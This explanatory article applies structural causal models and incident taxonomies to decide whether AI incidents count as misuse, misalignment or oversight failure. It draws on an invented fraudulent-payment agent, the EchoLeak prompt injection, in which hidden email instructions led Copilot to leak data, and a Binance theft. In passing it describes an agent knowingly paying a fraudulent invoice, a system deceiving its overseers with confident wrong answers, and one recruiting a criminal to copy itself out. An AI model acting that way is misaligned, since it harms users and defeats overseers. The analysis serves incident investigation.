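# Assigning causal responsibility among users, developers and models in AI incidents

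## The question and the tools for answering it

Causal attribution means identifying which events and conditions brought about an outcome. When an AI system has played a part in some harm, investigators, courts, regulators and the companies concerned have to do this. Their answer affects how people classify the incident: misuse if a person deliberately turned the system to harm, misalignment if the system knowingly went against its developer's or user's wishes, and oversight failure if the people or safeguards meant to prevent the harm did not. Philosophers and computer scientists have a formal tool for causal attribution, the structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations for how each depends on the others. An analyst uses it to work out what would have happened if something had been different. The question is whether the analyst can also use it to decide which label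 an incident deserves.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, point out that harms typically come from a combination of human behaviour, AI failures and inadequate oversight, so society and its courts have to select among several real causes. This difficulty arises before any dispute about proof.

### An invented incident

A company uses an AI agent, a language model that can act through other software, to pay its suppliers. An employee asks the agent to pay an invoice, and it sends $40,000 to a supplier that does not exist. Neither the developer's filter for suspicious transfers nor the company's human reviewer for large payments stops it. Later tests show that the agent would have paid the same invoice without being asked, because its training had left it disposed to do so.

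Six letters stand for the facts. Each has the value 1 if the statement beside it is true and 0 if it is false.

- **U**: the user asked for the payment.
- **T**: training had left the model disposed to make it unasked.
- **F**: the developer's filter failed.
- **R**: no human reviewer stopped the payment.
- **A**: the agent made the payment (the act).
- **H**: the company lost the money (the harm).

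F and R record failures, so a value of 1 means that the safeguard did not work. On the afternoon in question, all six variables equal 1.

### Why "who caused it?" has several true answers

An auditor might blame the loss on the employee, a safety researcher on the training, and a regulator on the missing review. These explanations need not contradict one another. The philosopher David Lewis illustrates this in *Causal Explanation* with a car crash that depends on an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. One person calls the bald tire the cause, another the driver's drunkenness, and another the bad upbringing that made the driver reckless. On Lewis's account, they can all accept the same causal history but disagree about which part matters most for a particular inquiry. Someone assigning blame will pick out a different part from someone looking for what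 can be put right.

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock describe a road crash that four experts attribute to different causes. A traffic engineer points to the road design, an educator to poor driver training, a sociologist to the pub near the highway and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup. Halpern and Hitchcock regard each answer as reasonable, and a causal model can accommodate any of them if the analyst chooses suitable variables.

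An answer can still be false. Suppose the developer denies that training left the model with any such disposition, and the safety researcher insists that it did. They disagree about what the causal history contains, and running the AI model again without the employee's request would do much to settle the matter. A causal model is most useful for disputes like this one. It is less obviously useful to the auditor and the regulator, who may agree on every fact and still want to name different causes.

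### Actual and general causation

"The drought caused the famine" is a claim of actual causation because it is about one drought and one famine. "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is a claim of general causation, about a kind of event and what tends to follow from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) opens with these two examples.

Much of what people know about AI systems is general. Suppose tests show that models trained in a certain way make fraudulent payments in three trials out of a hundred. That is good evidence about the training method and a good reason to change it, but it does not establish that the training caused a particular fraudulent payment, just as the dangers of drowsy driving do not establish that a particular driver who crashed was sleepy. Equally, something that rarely causes harm may have caused it in a given incident. Halpern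 and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, distinguish the forward-looking question of whether one thing could bring about changes in another from the backward-looking question of whether it did, given everything relevant about a scenario. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to answer the forward-looking question, while labelling an incident requires answering the backward-looking one.

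### Variables, equations and background conditions

The standard teaching example is a forest fire. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, uses one variable for whether lightning struck, one for whether an arsonist dropped a lit match, and one for whether the forest burned. If either lightning or the match is enough, the fire variable equals the maximum of the other two, which is 1 as soon as one of them is 1. If the fire needs both, it equals their minimum, which is 1 only when both are 1. The payment incident uses each pattern once:

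A = max(U, T)

H = min(A, F, R)

In words, the act happens if the user asked for it or training had left the model disposed to do it. The harm happens if the act happens, the filter fails and there is no effective review.

The equals sign works like assignment in a computer program, which computes the right-hand side and stores the result on the left. It does not work in reverse. If a burglar had taken the same sum from the company's safe, the company would have suffered the same loss, but that loss would imply nothing about the agent.

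Everything the analyst takes for granted goes into the background conditions, which the technical literature calls exogenous variables. In the forest they include oxygen and dry wood. In the payment incident they include a working bank connection, enough money in the account, and whatever led the employee to make the request and the reviewer to miss it. These conditions fix the values of U, T, F and R, and the equations then fix A and H. Under Halpern's definition, only the model's own variables can be causes, not the background conditions. Oxygen therefore cannot be a cause of the forest fire in a model with no variable for it. An analyst studying fires on Mount Everest might well want to include one. By the same rule, the company's decision to give an AI agent control of its bank account cannot be a cause of the loss in the two equations above unless the analyst adds a variable for it.

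Halpern and Pearl's equations are deterministic, but they can describe a language model that chooses its words partly at random. Their background conditions include whatever is needed to make the relationships deterministic, so the random draws can be counted among them. T = 1 then means that, given the draws that occurred, the agent would have paid without being asked. An investigator will rarely know that for certain. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest assigning probabilities to the background conditions and to rival causal models, so that an investigator can say how probable it is that the training was a cause.

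An older objection applies to F and R because both are failures to do something. Some philosophers, including David Armstrong, hold that absences cause nothing and that only positive factors drive events. In a causal model, a cause is usually a variable having a certain value, and "nobody stopped the payment" is a value like any other. This does not refute Armstrong, but it lets an investigator treat a missing review in the same way as a fraudulent request, which matters because much of oversight failure consists of things people did not do.

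Halpern and Pearl argue that defining causes with a model made of causal equations is not circular, because the equations express only general knowledge. For example, H = min(A, F, R) is just as correct on a day when the agent pays only genuine suppliers. To find the actual causes of a particular loss, the analyst combines the equations with the values the variables took that day.

### Working an intervention by hand

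An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside. The analyst strikes out that variable's own equation, writes the chosen value in its place and leaves every other equation alone. Suppose the employee had never asked for the payment:

1. Set U to 0. T, F and R do not depend on U, so they stay at 1.
2. Compute the act: A = max(0, 1) = 1. The agent pays anyway, because of its training.
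3. Compute the harm: H = min(1, 1, 1) = 1. The company still loses the money.

Setting a value differs from learning it. An investigator who learned that the agent had made no payment could infer, from the first equation, that nobody had asked for one and that training had left no disposition to make one. An investigator who *sets* A to 0, imagining that something blocked the payment at the last moment, leaves U and T at 1, since the employee still asked and the disposition was still there. Similarly, low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading, but pushing the needle down does not change the weather. The change need not be something a person could have done. Halpern and Hitchcock (2012), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, require only that some independent process override the variable's usual causes, so a power cut would count.

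The equations have a single solution because no variable depends on itself, directly or indirectly. In real exchanges, however, a user and an agent respond to each other. Halpern and Pearl handle such loops by timestamping events, which here would mean using a separate variable for each message.

### The but-for test

The three steps above amount to the but-for test, which lawyers have long used. A factor is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of "cause in fact" in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. Courts also require "proximate cause", which means that the link between act and harm must not be too remote or too freakish for liability. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme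 Court explained how to apply the but-for test: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." The Court added that events often have more than one but-for cause. If a collision happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn, each failing may be a but-for cause.

Applied to the payment, the recipe gives these results:

| Single change | Act (A) | Harm (H) | But-for cause of the loss? |
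|---|---|---|---|
| The user does not ask (U = 0) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Training leaves no such disposition (T = 0) | 1 | 1 | No |
| The filter works (F = 0) | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| A reviewer stops the payment (R = 0) | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| The agent does not pay (A = 0) | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The filter, the review and the agent's act all pass the but-for test, but the employee's request for the payment and the training do not. The employee can correctly say that the agent would have paid anyway, and the developer can correctly say that the request would have led to the payment whatever the training had been. Yet if U and T are both set to 0, the payment never happens. The but-for test misses this because it changes only one variable at a time. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore treat but-for dependence as sufficient for actual causation, but not necessary.

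### Where the approach comes from

The idea behind the but-for test goes back at least to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that a cause is something such that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." Hume offered this as a restatement of a different definition, on which causes are events that events of another kind regularly follow, and he never developed the idea. Lewis (1973) developed it in *Causation* by giving an account of what makes statements about unrealised possibilities true, then counting one event as a cause of another if a chain of events links them, each depending on the one before. The chain helps in some cases where a backup was ready. It does not help the auditor who wants to name the employee, because the agent's act does not depend on the request, so the first link is missing.

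Equations of this kind are older than Lewis's theory and seem to begin with Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave them their present form in the 1990s and used them to define actual causation, a definition that he and Halpern later revised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) now describes the framework as dominant in discussions of both actual and general causation. Roughly, under Halpern and Pearl's definition, a factor can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it with certain other facts changed, so the employee's request and the training could still count as causes.

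Suppose the definition does restore U, T, F and R as causes of the loss. The investigator still has to choose a category to write on the form. The request suggests misuse, the disposition suggests misalignment, and the filter and the reviewer suggest oversight failure. The six variables also leave out a good deal, including the employee's intent. U is 1 whether the employee invented the supplier to steal the money or passed on a swindler's convincing invoice in good faith, and few people would call the second case misuse.

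## What the labels misuse, misalignment and oversight failure claim

Someone who calls an incident misuse, misalignment or oversight failure is saying more than what caused it. Researchers at Google DeepMind have published definitions that make some of the additions explicit. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas of risk:

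- **Misuse**: a user intentionally has the AI system do something harmful, against the developer's intent. A hacker might use it to attack critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment**: the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might give confident answers that convince its human overseers but that it knows are wrong.
- **Mistakes**: the AI system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
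- **Structural risks**: many people, organisations or AI systems interact to cause a harm that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented.

The definition of structural risks amounts to a but-for test in which no single change would have prevented the harm. Read literally, it may also cover a harm that two careless people each did enough to cause, since correcting only one of them would not have prevented it.

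Shah and colleagues defined these areas to group risks that call for similar precautions, and they warn that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Oversight failure is not one of their areas, but they treat monitoring and review as defences against the other risks.

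It does have a place in a scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes six mechanisms, half of them intentional:

| Mechanism | What happens |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm |
| AI misuse | A user turns the system to harm against the developer's intentions |
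| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes what the system does |
| AI failures | The system makes an error, malfunctions or produces biased output |
| Failures of human oversight | People supervising the system miss its errors or fail to overrule it |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does not suit its setting |

Hoffmann's oversight category concerns people. In broader usage, oversight failure also covers automated safeguards, such as the filter in the payment incident.

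### Whose wishes count, and what counts as knowing

Shah and colleagues measure misalignment against the developer's intent alone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call a system aligned, as a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. The difference matters when designers and users want different things. Suppose the employee in the payment incident is a thief, and the agent recognises the invoice as fraudulent but pays it because the employee asked. The agent is doing what its user wants, but it is also knowingly causing a harm that the developer did not intend, so on Shah and colleagues' wording the incident is both misuse and misalignment.

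Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a catastrophe through misuse seems to require a sufficiently aligned system, because the people in charge could not otherwise get it to carry out their plans reliably. The argument is about alignment with whoever gives the instructions. The same system could also be defying its developer, so the argument does not show that misuse and misalignment exclude each other.

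Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in an unusually wide sense. They count harmful behaviour as misaligned if it happened for *intrinsic* reasons that the designers would not endorse. Intrinsic reasons lie in the system itself or in its training, so the system could in principle have predicted them, even if it could not put them into words. They count the behaviour as a mistake if the harm depended on an *extrinsic* fact about the outside world that the system had no access to. Their example is a joke about death made to a user who, unknown to the system, is at a funeral.

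On this definition, a lending system that rejects applicants because they belong to a minority can be misaligned. Hoffmann would classify the same bias as an AI failure. An investigator therefore has to settle which sense of "knowing" the form uses before asking how to prove what a model knew.

### Three claims in each label

Each label combines a claim about causes with a claim about a norm, and most add a claim about somebody's knowledge or intention. The table separates these claims.

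| Label | Causal claim | Knowledge or intention | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user's instructions contributed to the harm | The user meant to do harm | The use went against the developer's intent |
| Misalignment | The AI system's act contributed to the harm | The system knew that its developer or user did not want this | The act went against their wishes |
| Mistake | The AI system's act contributed to the harm | The system did not realise that harm would follow | The developer did not intend the result, but nobody need have broken a duty |
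| Oversight failure | A working check would have prevented or stopped the harm | Nothing in particular | A person or safeguard was supposed to provide that check |
| Structural risk | Many parties' actions combined to produce the harm | Nothing in particular | No single party is at fault |

The payment model includes only the information in the causal column. Three different stories fit it with all six variables set to 1. If the employee invented the supplier, there was misuse. If a swindler fooled the employee, and the agent had no sign of fraud either, the agent made a mistake. If the agent recognised the fraud and paid anyway, it was misaligned. The equations and values are the same in all three stories, so they cannot determine which label is right.

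The causal claims behind two labels can also be true together. Suppose the agent would never have made the payment unasked, so that T is 0. The company then loses money only if someone requests the payment and both the filter and the review fail. Setting any one of U, F or R to 0 would prevent the loss, so the request, the filter's failure and the missing review are all but-for causes. An investigator who finds that a thief's request caused the loss can therefore still find that the missing review caused it too.

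Some lawyers have filed AI-written briefs that cite invented cases. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) judged that two failures were both necessary for the harm in these incidents. The system made up the cases, and the user did not check them.

Outright conflicts between labels are less common. A single act cannot be both misaligned and a mistake, because the system either knew it was causing harm or did not. A harm that one working safeguard would have prevented cannot be structural in Shah and colleagues' sense. Misuse and misalignment can both apply, since misuse depends on the user's state of mind and misalignment on what the system knew.

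The norm column can change a label even when the causes and intentions stay the same. A person who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate with a general-purpose image generator is misusing it, assuming its developer forbids this. If the same person uses an app built to make such images, Hoffmann's category is harm by design, because the developer intended that use, though the victim's injury and the user's motive may be the same.

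Calling an incident an oversight failure claims that someone had the job of checking and a fair chance to do it. Hoffmann describes an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom, whose provider used voice recognition to catch people sitting it for others. The software flagged 97% of the recordings over three years. Two employees had to agree before a result became invalid, yet the reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. Those reviewers clearly had a duty to check, but responsibility is less clear in the many crashes US regulators examined in which a car's autopilot handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. The driver was nominally supervising but had no time to act, so the manufacturer may be the one that broke a duty, if anyone did.

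### Deciding what is an AI incident

Before choosing a label, someone has to decide that an AI incident took place. The most widely shared definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes it in full. It covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or legal obligations, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Apart from the reference to rights and legal obligations, the definition is purely causal, so an event can qualify even if nobody knew about or intended the harm.

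CSET's threshold is narrower, since Hoffmann requires a "direct link" between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a non-profit public catalogue of such events, require less than either. They accept alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system is "implicated", as Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

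A causal model defines "direct" precisely, but whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the analyst includes. In the payment equations, the agent's act is a direct cause of the loss because A appears in the equation for H, whereas the request affects the loss only through A. If the analyst adds a variable for the bank's execution of the transfer, the act becomes an indirect cause too, even though the events are the same. A rule that depends on directness therefore also needs a standard for how finely to divide the causal chain.

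Ezell and colleagues set the labels aside and ask what should be fixed. Borrowing from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, they sort the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds:

- *System factors* are choices made in building the agent, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- *Contextual factors* are conditions at the time, including the task, the tools available and the information the agent reads.
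- *Cognitive errors* are breakdowns in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term describes behaviour and implies no human-like mind.

System and contextual factors lead to the cognitive error closest to the harm, so one incident will normally have entries of several kinds.

Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The surrounding software did not filter out the instructions (a system factor), and an attacker could place them in an inbox that the assistant read (a contextual factor). For the cognitive error, they suggest that Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

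Under the table's definitions, the agent would have made a mistake if it failed to recognise the commands, but its behaviour would be close to misalignment if it recognised and obeyed them. The email and the leaked data would look the same in both cases. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the agent's activity logs, including any written reasoning, and documentation of the system and the tools it used. Written reasoning could help distinguish the two cases, although they caution that it does not always reflect how a model reached its output.

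### How databases sort incidents

Public databases rarely have such records, and some of their schemes demand a single answer regardless. One scheme in the AI Incident Database is the causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. It has a field for the entity presented as the "main cause", one for intent and one for timing. Software filled in the fields automatically. The AI Incident Database gives these counts:

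| Field | Number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

The entity field allows only one value, so it loses information in cases like the invented court citations. The taxonomy defines AI as the main cause when the system itself generates harmful content, and a human as the main cause when someone uses the system improperly. Both definitions fit the lawyers' briefs. "Other" is available for ambiguous cases, but only eight incidents have that label.

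Each row of counts adds up to 988, so the rows presumably describe the same incidents. If so, at least 127 incidents must be labelled both "AI" and "intentional", because 416 incidents are intentional and only 289 have a human or "other" main cause. The intent field does not record whose intention it was, so these incidents could involve a system pursuing a goal of its own, or a fraudster's deepfake that the software attributed to AI because AI produced the video.

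A separate field for the type of risk suggests that deepfakes and similar incidents are the better explanation. It lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, and 261 under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. Of those 261, 253 involve a lack of capability or robustness, which leaves at most eight for all other subcategories combined, including AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes. Misalignment in that narrow sense is almost absent from the database. It could be much more common in Shah and colleagues' wide sense, since some of the 219 incidents of discrimination and toxicity might qualify.

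Other researchers allow several labels per incident. Li and colleagues labelled each of 499 generative AI incidents with every failure that applied. Malicious use was the most frequent, with 198 incidents, while invented facts accounted for 56. Hoffmann did the same with a random sample of 200 incidents of all kinds and linked 89 to AI failures. In another 48, nearly a quarter of the sample, she could not tell misuse from harm by design, because outsiders usually cannot see which model was involved or what its developer built it for.

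Schemes also differ in how they handle missing evidence about intent. Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise, but acknowledges that many fall between intentional and unintentional because they involve negligence or reckless disregard of foreseeable harm. MIT's incident tracker, which uses the same database, classifies about half of all incidents as intentional, compared with 42% in the counts above. A language model does the classifying, and MIT says it agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts working independently agree with each other. MIT doesn't give the rate of agreement, and if two experts often disagree, a model that does as well as an expert will often be wrong.

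Annotators are likely to disagree about these labels. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions, examples and procedures reduce disagreement but do not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experience. Li and colleagues had two people code most of the incidents independently and then settle every disagreement by discussion. This produces a clean dataset but hides how often the coders disagreed.

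The causal column is also uncertain. Paeth and colleagues point out that linking an AI system to a harm requires judging whether the harm would have happened without the system, which may be impossible to determine. One taxonomy in the database therefore marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". Li and colleagues describe their results as correlations because public reports seldom establish causation. All these totals also depend on what journalists choose to cover, so they are weak evidence of how common each kind of incident is.

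### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's own AI tools played a part. Greig (2026) reports the company's account in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*. In June an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance replaced the device, but the intruders had already learned about the development team. In September another engineer, lured by a fake job offer, downloaded an interview assignment that contained malware. The malware gave the attackers access to Binance's systems and let them replace legitimate tools with malicious ones. They took over two more devices from October 20, reached the software controlling the company's cryptocurrency wallets by October 29, and began moving money with stolen credentials.

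Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. The tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). A security expert interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* also describes Binance's AI tools as part of the hack.

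Hoffmann's category of attacks on AI systems fits the theft better than misuse does. The attackers meant harm and Binance did not want its tool used that way, but misuse is defined as a *user* turning a system to harm, and these were intruders who had broken into the company. Hoffmann notes that attacks often serve to make misuse possible. Even the attack category requires the harm to result from the AI system's behaviour. There was such behaviour if the attackers got the tool's model to follow their instructions, but if they replaced the program with malware under the same name, the model may have done nothing. The word "indirectly" in the OECD's definition of an AI incident could still bring the theft within it, while CSET's "direct link" might exclude it.

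Misalignment would require the tool to have knowingly acted against Binance's wishes. It would not have done so if it had mistaken an intruder's command for an engineer's, or if the attackers had replaced the program.

The case for oversight failure is stronger. Binance's protective software missed the malware on the engineer's device, and the company says it lost time during the theft because it had to work out how to revoke access. Yet these were general security measures, not ones meant to supervise an AI system. Unlike the missed malware, the slow response affected only the size of the theft, because almost $400 million had left in the first transactions, before the company began to investigate. The slow response could therefore pass the but-for test if the outcome is defined as the amount stolen, but not if it is defined as whether a theft occurred.

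## Building a causal model of an incident from the record

The payment incident came with its variables and equations. A real investigator starts with logs, emails and people's recollections, and has to decide what the model will contain before computing anything. Halpern and Hitchcock regard these decisions as partly subjective, because no set of variables is uniquely correct. Once an analyst has chosen the variables, however, the equations describe how each one responds to changes in the others, which is a matter of fact that anyone can in principle check. So an investigator has to justify the choice of variables by argument and support the equations with evidence.

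### Choosing the outcome and the variables

The choice of outcome can rule out a label before the analysis begins. The filter and the review are both causes of the company losing the money. But if the outcome is defined as the agent sending a payment to a fictitious supplier, neither can be a cause, because both come after that act, and the label "oversight failure" no longer applies.

An outcome can also presuppose an earlier event, which then cannot be one of its causes in the model. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a man who dies shortly before his 80th birthday, and a variable that records whether he dies then or lives on. Neither value makes sense if he was never born, so his birth cannot be a cause of his death in that model. Similarly, "the agent paid the invoice instead of querying it" only makes sense if the company uses an agent. An analyst who wants to examine the decision to use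 one needs an outcome that makes sense either way, such as the loss of the money.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest several requirements for the variables:

- **Different variables must be logically independent.** "The agent paid" and "the agent paid without checking the supplier" cannot both be variables, because the second cannot be true when the first is false. "The agent paid" and "the agent checked the supplier" can.
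- **The values of one variable must exclude each other.** A variable for whether the human or the AI contributed, with only those two values, breaks this rule because both may have done so.
- **Events at different times need different variables,** as with the messages in a conversation.
- **Rival accounts need a variable that would tell them apart.** If two people fired at a victim, the side on which the bullet entered may show whose shot killed.

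The analyst also has to choose a contrast for each variable, meaning the alternative to compare with what happened. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss soldiers who march when a sergeant and a major both order it, and who would obey the major if the orders conflicted. A model in which each officer either orders a march or stays silent cannot represent that rule, so the variables for the officers' orders need a third value for a different order.

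Whether the employee's request passes the but-for test also depends on what it is compared with. In the payment model, U = 0 means that the employee asks for nothing, and the agent pays anyway, so the request fails the test. It passes if the alternative is an instruction to pay nothing until someone has checked the supplier, provided the agent would have obeyed. Similarly, the filter made a difference compared with one that stops every fraud, but perhaps not compared with the filters that other developers use.

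Halpern and Hitchcock's intuition is that dividing events more finely does not change which ones count as causes if it only adds a step along an existing causal path, such as a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire. Adding a variable that opens a new path can change the result. For example, two causes that were each modeled as sufficient for the outcome may be remodeled so that one stopped the other from taking effect.

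A causal model needs a rule for which failures to act it includes, because almost anyone could have done something. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so a model could include 100 omissions. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) avoids this by giving an omission its own variable only if someone had a registered duty to act. This keeps the model small but builds a norm into it. If the company never wrote down a duty to review large payments, the missing review gets no variable and cannot be a cause in the model.

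### From variables to actors

An investigator usually wants to know about people and organisations, so each variable also needs an owner. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, divide variables into those that an agent controls and those that belong to the environment. For the payment incident, the assignments might look like this:

| Variable | Contrast | Who answers for it | Evidence |
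|---|---|---|---|
| U, the request | The employee asks for nothing | User | Message logs |
| T, the disposition | Training leaves no such disposition | Developer | Running the agent without the request |
| F, the filter's failure | The filter stops the payment | Developer | The filter's code and test payments |
| R, the missing review | A reviewer stops the payment | Deployer (the company) | Approval records and past performance |
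| A, the act | The agent does not pay | Disputed between developer and deployer | Payment logs |

The developer owns both T and F, but only F passed the but-for test. The developer therefore contributed to the loss through its filter but, on this test, not through its training. "The developer caused the loss" omits this distinction, which matters because a finding about the filter points to oversight failure, while one about the training points towards misalignment.

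Testing all of the developer's actions together does not show which of them caused the loss. Setting T and F to 0 together prevents the loss, but only because of the change to F, so a verdict on an actor has to be tied to specific conduct.

Whoever builds the model also chooses what to attribute to agents and what to treat as part of the environment. Kerkhove and colleagues model a car with a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant that brakes when the driver is distracted. They treat braking as the driver's action but the driver's attention as part of the environment. This is harmless for their purpose, which is to link causes to what groups of agents could have prevented, but in an accident inquiry it would mean that nobody answers for the distraction. Similarly, a company could treat its reviewer's tiredness as part of the environment, while a regulator might treat it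 as the result of a staffing decision.

### A model that clears its author

Suppose the developer submits its own model of the payment incident. The model has variables for the request, the act, the review and the loss, with the training and the filter as background conditions. Its equations are true. The agent pays whether or not the employee asks, and the company loses the money if the agent pays and nobody reviews the payment. In this model, the causes of the loss are the agent's act and the company's missing review. Nothing the developer did can be a cause, because background conditions cannot be causes in the model.

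*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) accepts that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that "can be abused". *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) compares the variables to the language of a discussion, in which nobody can invent new events during the discussion.

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that a causal model can be challenged. They imagine adding variables to the model one at a time. If the conclusion about a causal claim keeps changing, a lawyer can object to any model in the series, but if it stops changing, there is a strong reason to accept the model at which it stopped.

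This works well against a false verdict but poorly against an omission. When the company adds F to the developer's model, the missing review remains a cause and the filter's failure becomes another, so the developer's version was stable but incomplete. The other side can fix the omission by adding variables, but only if it knows that the filter exists and has access to its records, and the developer holds most of that information. An investigator who accepts a model from one party should therefore ask what that party controlled and left out.

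### What a log can establish

A complete log records the values that many of the variables took, such as that the employee asked, the agent paid and no reviewer intervened. It does not record what would have happened otherwise, which the equations state. T is an extreme case because the agent had no chance to act unasked that afternoon.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. In one dataset of attacks on agents, they found that 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the tasks they had labelled used that route by design, so the high share is not evidence that the route is especially dangerous.

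Researchers have nevertheless tried to automate how transcripts are read. The best-known test is Who&When, which *FALAT* (2026) describes as 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. For each run, human annotators recorded the responsible agent and the step of the decisive error, defined as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The best method in the original work identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

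Results have improved a good deal since, and two of the strongest methods date from October 2026. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error spreads from step to step before choosing its origin. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received.

| Method | Hand-built systems (58 runs): agent / step | Automatically generated systems (126 runs): agent / step | All 184 runs: agent / step |
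|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% / 32.8% | 66.7% / 50.0% | 69.0% / 44.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | 58.6% / 31.0% | 66.7% / 54.0% | 64.1% / 46.7% |

The last column combines the other two, weighted by number of runs. Automated readers still pick the wrong step more than half the time. Naming the agent is easier. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, one agent may act many times, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

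Who&When Pro, a successor benchmark, contains failures created by inserting an error into a successful run. Guo and colleagues find the right step in 80.9% of its runs from one system, 65.4% from another and 56.6% from a third. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have several acceptable answers.

Several steps in a failed run can each be a but-for cause, and Who&When's rule selects the earliest. This convention tends to select the agent that made the original mistake rather than the one that should have caught it. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When runs, an agent with a duty to check or coordinate stayed silent during the decisive error and was not the one the annotators named. High accuracy on this benchmark would mean agreeing with the annotators' convention, which an incident investigator may have good reason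 to reject.

### Re-running the episode

An investigator can test an equation directly by restoring the system to an earlier state, changing one thing and letting it continue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this method to score explanations of failure in a simulated back office for an online retailer:

1. They restore the state just before a chosen step and check that every recorded observation recurs exactly.
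2. They replace the agent's action at that step with one that a diagnosing model proposes, then let the same agent carry on, five times in all.
3. They repeat the procedure with the agent's original action, as a placebo.
4. They subtract the placebo's success rate from that of the replacement.

The placebo matters because an agent may succeed on a second attempt for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. Canale and Soulis tried 13 leading models on 62 failures that recurred reliably. The best raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, although the differences between models were too small to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. A successful repair shows that the outcome depended on the repaired step, but not that the run first went wrong there, since a good action late in a run can make up for an early mistake.

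For the payment incident, the most useful experiment is to restore the agent to its state just before the request, leave the request out and see whether the agent still pays. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe other changes to an agent's history, such as repairing an earlier error or keeping the words the same while changing their apparent source. In work they cite, attributing a false claim to a different source made models explicitly correct it more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. An investigator could therefore test whether the agent paid because its user gave the instruction or because the words appeared on the invoice.

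A re-run is only as reliable as the restored state it starts from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored copies of each state. The copies always agreed with one another but departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the random-number generator's position, and including it removed every discrepancy.

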